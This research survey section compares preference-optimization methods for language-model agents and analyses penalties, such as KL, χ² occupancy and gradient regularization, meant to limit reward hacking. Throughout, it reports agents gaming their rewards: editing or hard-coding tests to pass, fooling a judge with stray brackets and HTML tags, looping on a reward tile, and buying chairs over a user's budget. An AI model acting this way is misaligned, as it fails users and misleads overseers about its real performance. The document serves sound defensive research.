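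In the first comparison, the rejected trajectories were noisy, with repeated actions or meaningless words. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. "Unseen" tasks differ in kind from those in training.

| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.474 | 0.540 |
| Llama-2-7B, DMPO | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 | 0.433 | 0.550 |
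| Mistral-7B, DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.883 |
| Mistral-7B, DMPO | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.651 | 0.742 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of ten comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.006. The test sets contain between 134 and 241 tasks, too few to make most of these differences convincing.

In the second comparison, Shi and colleagues removed the noisy trajectories and trained Llama-2-7B. ETO is an earlier method that applies the DPO loss to whole trajectories, without DMPO's weights.

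| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Best of 10 samples | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.576 |
| Fine-tuning on successful samples | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning comes from training on preferences at all. DMPO clearly beat ETO only on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks.

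These scores measure task reward, not protection against a flawed reward. In one example, a user wants green velvet dining chairs for under $200. The DMPO-trained agent notes that the price is slightly over budget, buys the chairs anyway and receives the full reward.

### Is the gain from occupancy or from reweighting?

DMPO's occupancy constraint is equivalent to an action-distribution penalty with more weight on early turns. DMPO's states are full histories, so the result of Lang and colleagues applies, and the occupancy KL is a weighted sum of the KL divergences at each turn. With the discounted, normalized occupancy measure that DMPO uses, the weight on turn $k$ is exactly $\phi(k,T)$.

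This also weakens the argument that the constraint reduces compounding error. Shi and colleagues borrow this argument from imitation learning, where an occupancy constraint steers a system back to states that the expert visits. But a mistake stays in the agent's history, so the agent can never return to an expert's history. SequenceMatch can return only because its backspace removes the mistake from the state.

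Nor does extending DPO to several turns require an occupancy constraint. Yu and colleagues prove that the constants cancel by themselves in a deterministic environment. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total of reward minus KL penalty that a policy can still collect from state $s$. Under the best policy $\pi^*$, every action satisfies

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

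When we sum over a trajectory, the values of all intermediate states cancel, and only $V$ of the first state remains. Both trajectories start from the same prompt, so this term cancels too, whatever their lengths. The result is a DPO loss with equal weights, as in ETO. In a random environment, observations that are better or worse than expected leave extra terms that do not cancel. However, Shi and colleagues define the next state as a function of the current state and action, so their environment is deterministic.

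DMPO's weights may still help for a simpler reason that doesn't require an occupancy measure. Low weights on late turns may keep the model from learning much from long stretches of repeated actions. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that small values of $\gamma$ worked best with noisy rejected trajectories and larger values with clean ones. It also fits the finding that DPO got worse as the noisy trajectories got longer, while DMPO did not.

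#### Later comparisons

Ma and colleagues trained ETO and DMPO on the same data in SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social role-play such as negotiation. With Llama-3.1-8B, ETO scored 5.45 on average and DMPO 5.43, compared with 5.16 for the supervised model. With a Mistral model, the two methods differed by at most 0.04 on any measure. DMPO's weights therefore made no visible difference, but the paper prints them without the factor $\gamma^k$, so its version of DMPO may have favoured early turns less than the original.

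Their own method, SDPO, scored 5.63. It finds the turn where a conversation went wrong, samples better continuations from there, and trains on short segments of equal length with equal weights. Training collapsed when the rejected segment was two turns longer than the preferred one. So length differences can matter in practice, at least for segments that stop before the conversation ends. The cancellation above does not cover such segments.

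Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied DMPO in *LiteCoder-Terminal* to a 4-billion-parameter agent that works in a command line. They sampled two runs in each of 602 environments and kept the pairs in which one run passed more checks than the other. The DMPO-trained agent did better than the supervised agent on two benchmarks, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of DMPO's weights from the effect of preference training.

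Other recent methods choose the weights differently. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to turns where the reference model was uncertain, wherever they occur. Its loss, like SequenceMatch's, comes from imitation learning. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) combines preferences over whole trajectories, single steps and groups of related actions. If the best weights depend on which turns matter, there is no particular reason to prefer the weights given by a discounted occupancy measure.

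### A penalty on summary states for a coding agent

When several histories share a state, an occupancy penalty can have effects that no reweighting of action penalties can reproduce. No published training run from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply such a penalty to a language model agent. The feature-distance penalty of Miao and colleagues is similar, but they designed it for single responses.

The closest method for agents, from *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026), subtracts a fixed amount of reward whenever an observation has already occurred in the same run. The penalty raised success rates and reduced invalid and repeated actions in ALFWorld and WebShop. It has no reference policy, so it applies even to useful repetition. For example, a coding agent that reruns a failing test after each attempted fix would lose reward every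 time the same error message reappeared.

Dupty and colleagues argue that the agent can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state, because it controls its actions but not its observations. This holds in ALFWorld, where the observations come from fixed templates. But at a command line, an agent could print the time with every command to make each output new. A summary state should therefore contain only things the agent cannot easily vary.

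The following design applies this to an agent that fixes bugs. The agent can edit every file, including the tests, and earns one point if the tests pass at the end of the run. Sometimes a test is out of date and the agent is right to change it, so the developer does not want to forbid all edits to tests. All numbers in the example are invented.

#### What to record

At the end of each run, a program outside the agent's reach compares the repository with its original copy and records:

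- whether the agent changed, deleted or disabled an existing test, only added new tests, or did neither. Changes to test settings, dependencies and build scripts count as changes to existing tests;
- whether the tests pass;
- whether the task asked for changes to the tests.

The record needs to include the test result because the reward depends on it. It also needs to include the type of task, because pooling different types can hide a change in behaviour. An agent could stop editing tests where the task requires it and start editing them elsewhere, without changing the overall rate of test edits.

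#### Which reference runs to collect

The reference is the supervised agent before reinforcement learning, run with the same tasks, tools and time limits as the new policy.

Rare outcomes determine how many runs the developer needs. If the reference changes a test and passes in 1% of runs, then 2,000 runs contain about 20 examples, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 22% of its value. With 200 runs, there is a 13% chance of seeing no examples, which would make the estimated ratio infinite. Adding half a run to each count prevents an infinite ratio. Because there are only a few summary states, the developer can count outcomes instead of training a classifier.

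#### Visit rates and charges

The table covers tasks whose instructions did not include changing the tests. A state with reference rate $q$ and new rate $p$ adds $(p-q)^2/q$ to the χ² divergence.

| State at the end of the run | Reference | New policy | Ratio | Added to χ² | Reward after charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test changed, tests pass | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 0.025 | 0.93 |
| Only new tests added, tests pass | 12% | 12% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
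| No existing test changed, tests fail | 45% | 22% | 0.49 | 0.118 | 0.14 |
| Existing test changed, tests pass | 1% | 15% | 15 | 1.960 | −2.86 |
| Existing test changed, tests fail | 2% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | **2.108** | |

The share of runs with passing tests rose from 53% to 77%, but more than half of the increase comes from runs in which the agent edited the tests. Those runs account for 93% of the χ² divergence.

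Suppose the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.6. Its standard deviation under the reference is 0.5, so the theorem's coefficient is $0.5\times\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.4$. The penalty is then $0.4\times\sqrt{2.108}\approx 0.58$, which exceeds the gain of 0.24, so the new policy scores below the reference. As in ORPO, the charge for a single run is

$$\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2.108}}\,(\text{ratio}-1).$$

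A run that passes after changing an existing test has a ratio of 15 and loses 3.86 points, which leaves −2.86. The penalty is nearly as strong when the problem is small. If the agent changed tests and passed in 2% of runs instead of 1%, and failed correspondingly less often without such changes, it would gain 0.01 in proxy reward and incur a penalty of 0.04.

The penalty also applies to legitimate improvements. Suppose the agent leaves the tests alone and raises the first row from 40% to 55% by failing less often. The proxy gain is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.13, so the change is only just worthwhile. The developer would probably want a smaller coefficient and would need a sweep to find it. A good coefficient may not exist, since none worked in many of the gridworld tests in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026).

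#### How the charge reaches the agent's actions

Each run of perhaps 40 commands gets a single charge, which the developer subtracts from the run's reward before training as usual with an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO. These algorithms make the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. The average reward after charges is 0.19, so a run that passed by changing a test is about 3 points below average, and training makes all of its commands less likely.

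Most of those commands were harmless, such as opening a file or searching for a function. They also occur in honest runs, which score above average when they pass, so the increases and decreases in their probability largely cancel over many runs. The command that edits the test occurs mainly in penalized runs, so it becomes rarer.

The developer can speed this up by subtracting 3.86 points as soon as the agent changes an existing test, so that the penalty falls on the command that caused it. The developer returns the points if the agent restores the test, and a correction at the end brings the run's total to the value in the table.

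The visit rates change during training, so the developer must keep recalculating them from recent runs. When the agent goes back to changing tests in 1% of runs, the ratio returns to one and the penalty disappears.

#### What the summary would miss

The agent could leave the tests alone and write code that recognizes their inputs and returns the expected answers. The record would show unchanged tests that pass, and the run would earn 0.93 points. To catch this, the developer could add the results of hidden tests to the record. If runs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones became more common than under the reference, their penalty would rise.

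The developer can also make the reward harder to exploit. Peng and colleagues had the model that wrote their tests try to pass them with empty files and hard-coded answers, then strengthen any test it passed this way. If no task requires changes to existing tests, restoring the originals before scoring is simpler than penalizing the edits.

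## When the penalty fails, and how to choose between it, a KL penalty and other restraints

A penalty for diverging from a reference model protects the true reward only if the reference behaves well, good new behaviour is closer to it than hacking is, the state captures the difference between the two, and the designer knows how far to trust the proxy reward. Training curves often look healthy even when one of these conditions fails.

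### A reference model that already hacks

Suppose a reference model solves a coding problem honestly in 20% of its responses, passes the tests by a trick in 5%, and fails in 75%. The reward is 1 for passing. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the trick still accounts for a fifth of all passes. Once nearly every response passes, the model uses the trick in about 20% of its responses, up from 5%.

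Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state the general result in *Wrong the Same Way* for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the share of hacks among accepted responses to a prompt is the same as under the reference model, whatever the penalty coefficient. The χ²-optimal policy has the same property, because its formula also depends only on the score and the reference probability. The true reward in the example still rises from 20% to 80%, so this is not reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

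Actual training can depart from this optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. These wrong answers started at about 13% of accepted answers. Their share fell to 2.5% when the wrong answer was different for every problem, but ended at 16% on average when it was the same for all 64. With the same wrong answer and a higher learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the checker rejects an answer on one problem, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. Developers should therefore first fix the checker errors that let the model repeat a wrong answer across many prompts. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

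Developers cannot detect this failure from the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the record of responses, rewards and gradients has the same distribution whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. They also show that a KL penalty limits how far the frequency of hacks can move from the reference's, but not whether it rises or falls. The developer therefore has to check a sample of the reference's accepted responses before training, using something other than the verifier. If 1% of the accepted responses are hacks, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

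### Hacks outside the state and misplaced trust in the proxy

If a summary state omits the hack, the occupancy divergence stays low while the proxy reward climbs. Harmless progress can produce the same pattern. The developer can compare the summary's KL divergence with the summed action KL, which is never smaller. If the summary's divergence is 0.05 nats and the summed KL is 40, nearly all of the change lies outside the recorded state. Most of that change may be rewording, so the developer still has to read some runs or score them with a second evaluator. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a leaky evaluator to reward coding models during training and a strict one only to audit them. A growing gap between the two pass rates is a direct sign of hacking.

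An overestimated correlation makes the penalty too weak. Suppose the designer believes $r=0.9$ and sets $\lambda=0.44\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$, but the true correlation is 0.6, which requires $\lambda=0.8\,\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Consider a policy with a χ² of 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.22 standard deviations, just enough to offset the penalty. The designer thinks the theorem rules out a loss, but with the correct correlation, the max-min formula allows a loss of 0.23 standard deviations.

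This can happen when the judge that supplied the labels shares the proxy's errors, or when there were too few labels. The designer can detect it by having people label new responses from the trained policy. If training had not exploited the proxy's errors, the true reward would have risen by about $r$ times the proxy gain, or 0.20 standard deviations here. A much smaller rise means the policy gained part of its score from those errors.

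### When good behaviour is as far away as the hack

A coefficient must be small enough to let the policy improve and large enough to prevent hacking. Sometimes no value meets both conditions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested how often this happens in four gridworlds. In one of them, Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks score ten points each.

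The test compares three policies. The frozen policy learned in a version of the world without the hack and then stopped learning, and it serves as the reference. The hacking policy trained on the proxy reward and the oracle on the true reward. Let $J_F$, $J_H$ and $J_O$ be their proxy returns, and let $D_H$ and $D_O$ be the distances of the hacking and oracle occupancy measures from the frozen one. A suitable $\lambda$ must rank the oracle above both of the others:

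$$J_O-\lambda D_O>J_F,\qquad J_O-\lambda D_O>J_H-\lambda D_H.$$

The first inequality gives an upper limit, $\lambda<(J_O-J_F)/D_O$. If the hack is farther away than the oracle, the second gives a lower limit, $\lambda>(J_H-J_O)/(D_H-D_O)$. When the hack earns more proxy reward than the oracle, some $\lambda$ satisfies both only if

$$\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}>\frac{J_H-J_F}{D_H}.$$

In other words, the oracle has to gain more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hack does.

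The team trained each policy with ten random seeds and estimated its occupancy measure from 1,000 runs. They turned the learned action values into probabilities in two ways. One was a softmax, which makes an action's probability rise smoothly with its value. The other was a rule that takes the best action, with a 5% chance of taking a random one instead. The table shows the share of seeds for which no coefficient exists.

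| | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Softmax, KL | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Best action, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 40% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Best action, KL | 60% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Overall, no coefficient worked in 118 of 160 cases. The way of adding randomness mattered a great deal, and the divergence mattered much less.

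#### An invented case

Suppose a coding agent's proxy is the share of tests it passes. The reference passes 50%. An honestly improved agent passes 70% at a distance of 2 from the reference, and a hacking agent passes 95% at a distance of 3.5.

| $\lambda$ | Reference | Honest agent | Hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.43 |
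| 0.20 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The honest agent would need $\lambda$ to be both below 0.10 and above 0.17, which is impossible. In a coefficient sweep, this failure appears as a jump from a hacking policy under weak penalties to the reference policy under strong ones, with no setting that improves the audited reward.

If the distance is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a penalty on plain χ² would solve the problem, because squaring penalizes the farther behaviour more. The squared distances are 4 and 12.25, and any coefficient between 0.03 and 0.05 ranks the honest agent first. The gridworld test did not include this form, although Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their language model.

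#### What the test leaves out

The test only scores three finished policies and doesn't train any with the penalty. Training might produce a policy that is better or worse than all three. For instance, a policy could choose at random, at the start of each run, whether to act as the reference or the hacker. Under $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, a smaller share of hacking lowers the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. Under KL or plain χ², the penalty falls faster than the gain, so a small amount of hacking still gives a net gain even at a coefficient that ranks the oracle first.

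That amount can be tolerable. In the previous section's coding-agent design, every passing run earns one point, so the exact optimum raises honest passes and passes with edited tests by the same factor. Passes with edited tests start at 1% of runs and can reach at most 1.9%, even if every run passes.

The choice of reference also matters. Occupancy penalties worked well in the tomato gridworld of Laidlaw and colleagues, where the reference was a slightly randomized version of a policy trained on the true reward, so it was already close to good behaviour. A frozen policy that has never seen the full environment may be far from good behaviour. Like Lemma A.3, the test shows that the penalty can block improvement, but its percentages apply only to the references it used.

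The paper's own method needs no reference policy. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the algorithm simulates further training with and without that experience. It discards the experience if including it would lead to a policy that scores worse under the agent's current reward and value estimates. The method came close to the oracle in all seven tasks tested. However, it needs initial data free of hacks, and the simulated training would take a lot of compute for a language model.

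### How developers use KL penalties now

Lambert reports that the KL penalty remains standard in RLHF. Practice in RLVR is divided. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes the penalty as "commonly added", and DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model using GRPO with the penalty included. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for training stability.

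One reason to drop it is that it slows learning and may not improve the result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some researchers also consider it needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, where a good solution may look very different from what the base model usually writes.

This objection applies even more strongly to χ². If the reference finds a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts and the reward for it is 1, a KL coefficient of 0.1 is low enough that the reward for always giving that solution exceeds the penalty. A χ² coefficient would have to be below 0.0001.

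If the penalty is removed altogether and the reward is 0 or 1, every policy whose responses all pass is optimal, including one that passes only by hacking. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows, however, that as the KL coefficient approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to passing responses. A very small KL penalty therefore favours passing solutions in the same proportions as the reference model, although experiments by Li and colleagues show that actual training may not preserve these proportions.

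*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual KL penalty, or with none, forget earlier skills and become less likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. It proposes penalties such as the reversed KL divergence, which grows when a policy stops giving solutions that the reference gives. This penalty protects old skills but does little to prevent new hacks, as the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response showed.

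### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues replace the distance from a reference with a penalty on the gradient of the expected proxy reward:

$$J(\pi_\theta,\tilde R)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta,\tilde R)\big\|^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength. A large gradient means that small changes to the weights alter the score a lot. They argue that hacks often sit on such sharp peaks. For example, a judge model may give a wrong answer a high score because of its exact formatting. If the true reward changes little between similar answers, a sharp peak in the proxy must be an error.

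To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction in which the gradient's size increases. In one mathematics experiment, this lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

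The first three columns below give win rates against reference answers in RLHF, judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The remaining columns give accuracy on school mathematics after training with a rule-based reward or a small judge model. All models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

| | RLHF, 0.5B | RLHF, 1.5B | RLHF, 3B | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
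| KL | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization ranked first in every column, and the choice of restraint mattered most with the judge model. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, which makes it a warning signal that takes little compute.

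The KL results may understate how well a KL penalty can work. Ackermann and colleagues tuned its coefficient for RLHF but not for mathematics, where they reused a value from the RLHF experiments. They also added the KL term to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. With GRPO's usual KL term, this gives the reversed divergence, which was also a problem in the KL runs of Laidlaw and colleagues.

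The theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text well. The method also doesn't correct proxy errors where the proxy reward is flat. In an extreme case from Moya and colleagues, a checker accepts every response, so the gradient and the correction are both zero, however many responses are wrong. They prove that no method using only the checker's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking correct responses. Their correction uses labels from audits to make known hacks less likely without slowing the growth in the share of responses the checker accepts. In a language model whose correctness was falling as its reward rose, this correction reversed the decline.

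### Language model agents in safety gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted nine safety gridworlds to text. Some models hacked the reward without any training on these gridworlds. In Boat Race, the intended task is to complete laps, but the reward is for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth on a single tile.

They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. In Boat Race, the 7-billion-parameter model's proxy reward reached about 22, while its true reward ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. More detailed credit for individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, and a longer history did not help. A small bonus for random choices made no difference in the worlds where the models hacked the reward, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

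All of these runs included a KL loss with a coefficient of 0.01. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the coefficient or test an occupancy penalty. The study shows that a weak KL term did not prevent the hacking, but not whether a stronger or different penalty would have.

There is reason to doubt that the penalty would help in Boat Race. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's true reward was −23, so the trained policy beat its reference despite the exploit. A guarantee of doing no worse than such a bad reference helps little. The models also never tried a full lap during training, and a penalty cannot reinforce behaviour that neither the policy nor the reference produces. The penalty would first need a better reference, such as a model fine-tuned on demonstrations of full laps.

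### A decision guide

#### Single responses scored by a reward model

A KL penalty is a good starting point, and subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient. The penalty takes little compute, and in the RLHF scores of Laidlaw and colleagues the best KL and χ² settings were nearly equal. χ² is the better choice when a careful sweep of coefficients isn't feasible, because it worked over a wider range of them, or when the reward model gives unchecked high scores to unusual responses. Gradient regularization is a third option worth trying and comparing using an independent judge. Its results are promising but come mainly from one team and small models.

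#### Long reasoning

If a reliable program checks the answers, a very small KL penalty or none is a good starting point, and effort is better spent on the checker. The model may have to move far from the reference to find new solutions, and no penalty towards the reference removes errors that the reference already makes. KL is worth adding if training is unstable, and the reversed KL is worth adding if the model loses old skills. χ² over whole responses is a poor choice because its estimates are too noisy for long texts.

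If a judge model scores the answers, training should include a restraint from the start. Without one, the larger model in the mathematics experiment fell to 1.9% accuracy. It is worth comparing a KL penalty with gradient regularization and auditing a sample of high-scoring answers throughout training.

#### Agents with tools

The first step is to remove the opportunity for the hack where possible, for example by restoring the original tests before scoring. This stops the hack whatever the reference does and requires no coefficient. If the reference is competent, the next step is to use an ordinary KL penalty and track its sum over each run.

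An occupancy penalty on a summary state is worth adding if a few recorded outcomes capture the main danger. Before training, the developer needs to estimate how much proxy reward honest improvement and hacking each gain per unit of distance. In the coding-agent design, a rise in honest passes from 40% to 55% gains 0.46 points per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, while a rise in edited-test passes from 1% to 15% gains 0.10. A coefficient between 0.10 and 0.46 allows the first change and blocks the second. If hacking gained more per unit than honest improvement, no coefficient would do both, and the developer would need a better reference or a better reward. This penalty remains experimental for language model agents, so the developer also needs a run without it for comparison.

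Audits should use runs as long as those in deployment, because shorter runs can make an agent look safer than it is. *SpecBench* (2026) found proxy gains without real gains in 73.8% of evaluations on a benchmark for optimizing kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The gap between proxy and real performance widened as agents took more steps.
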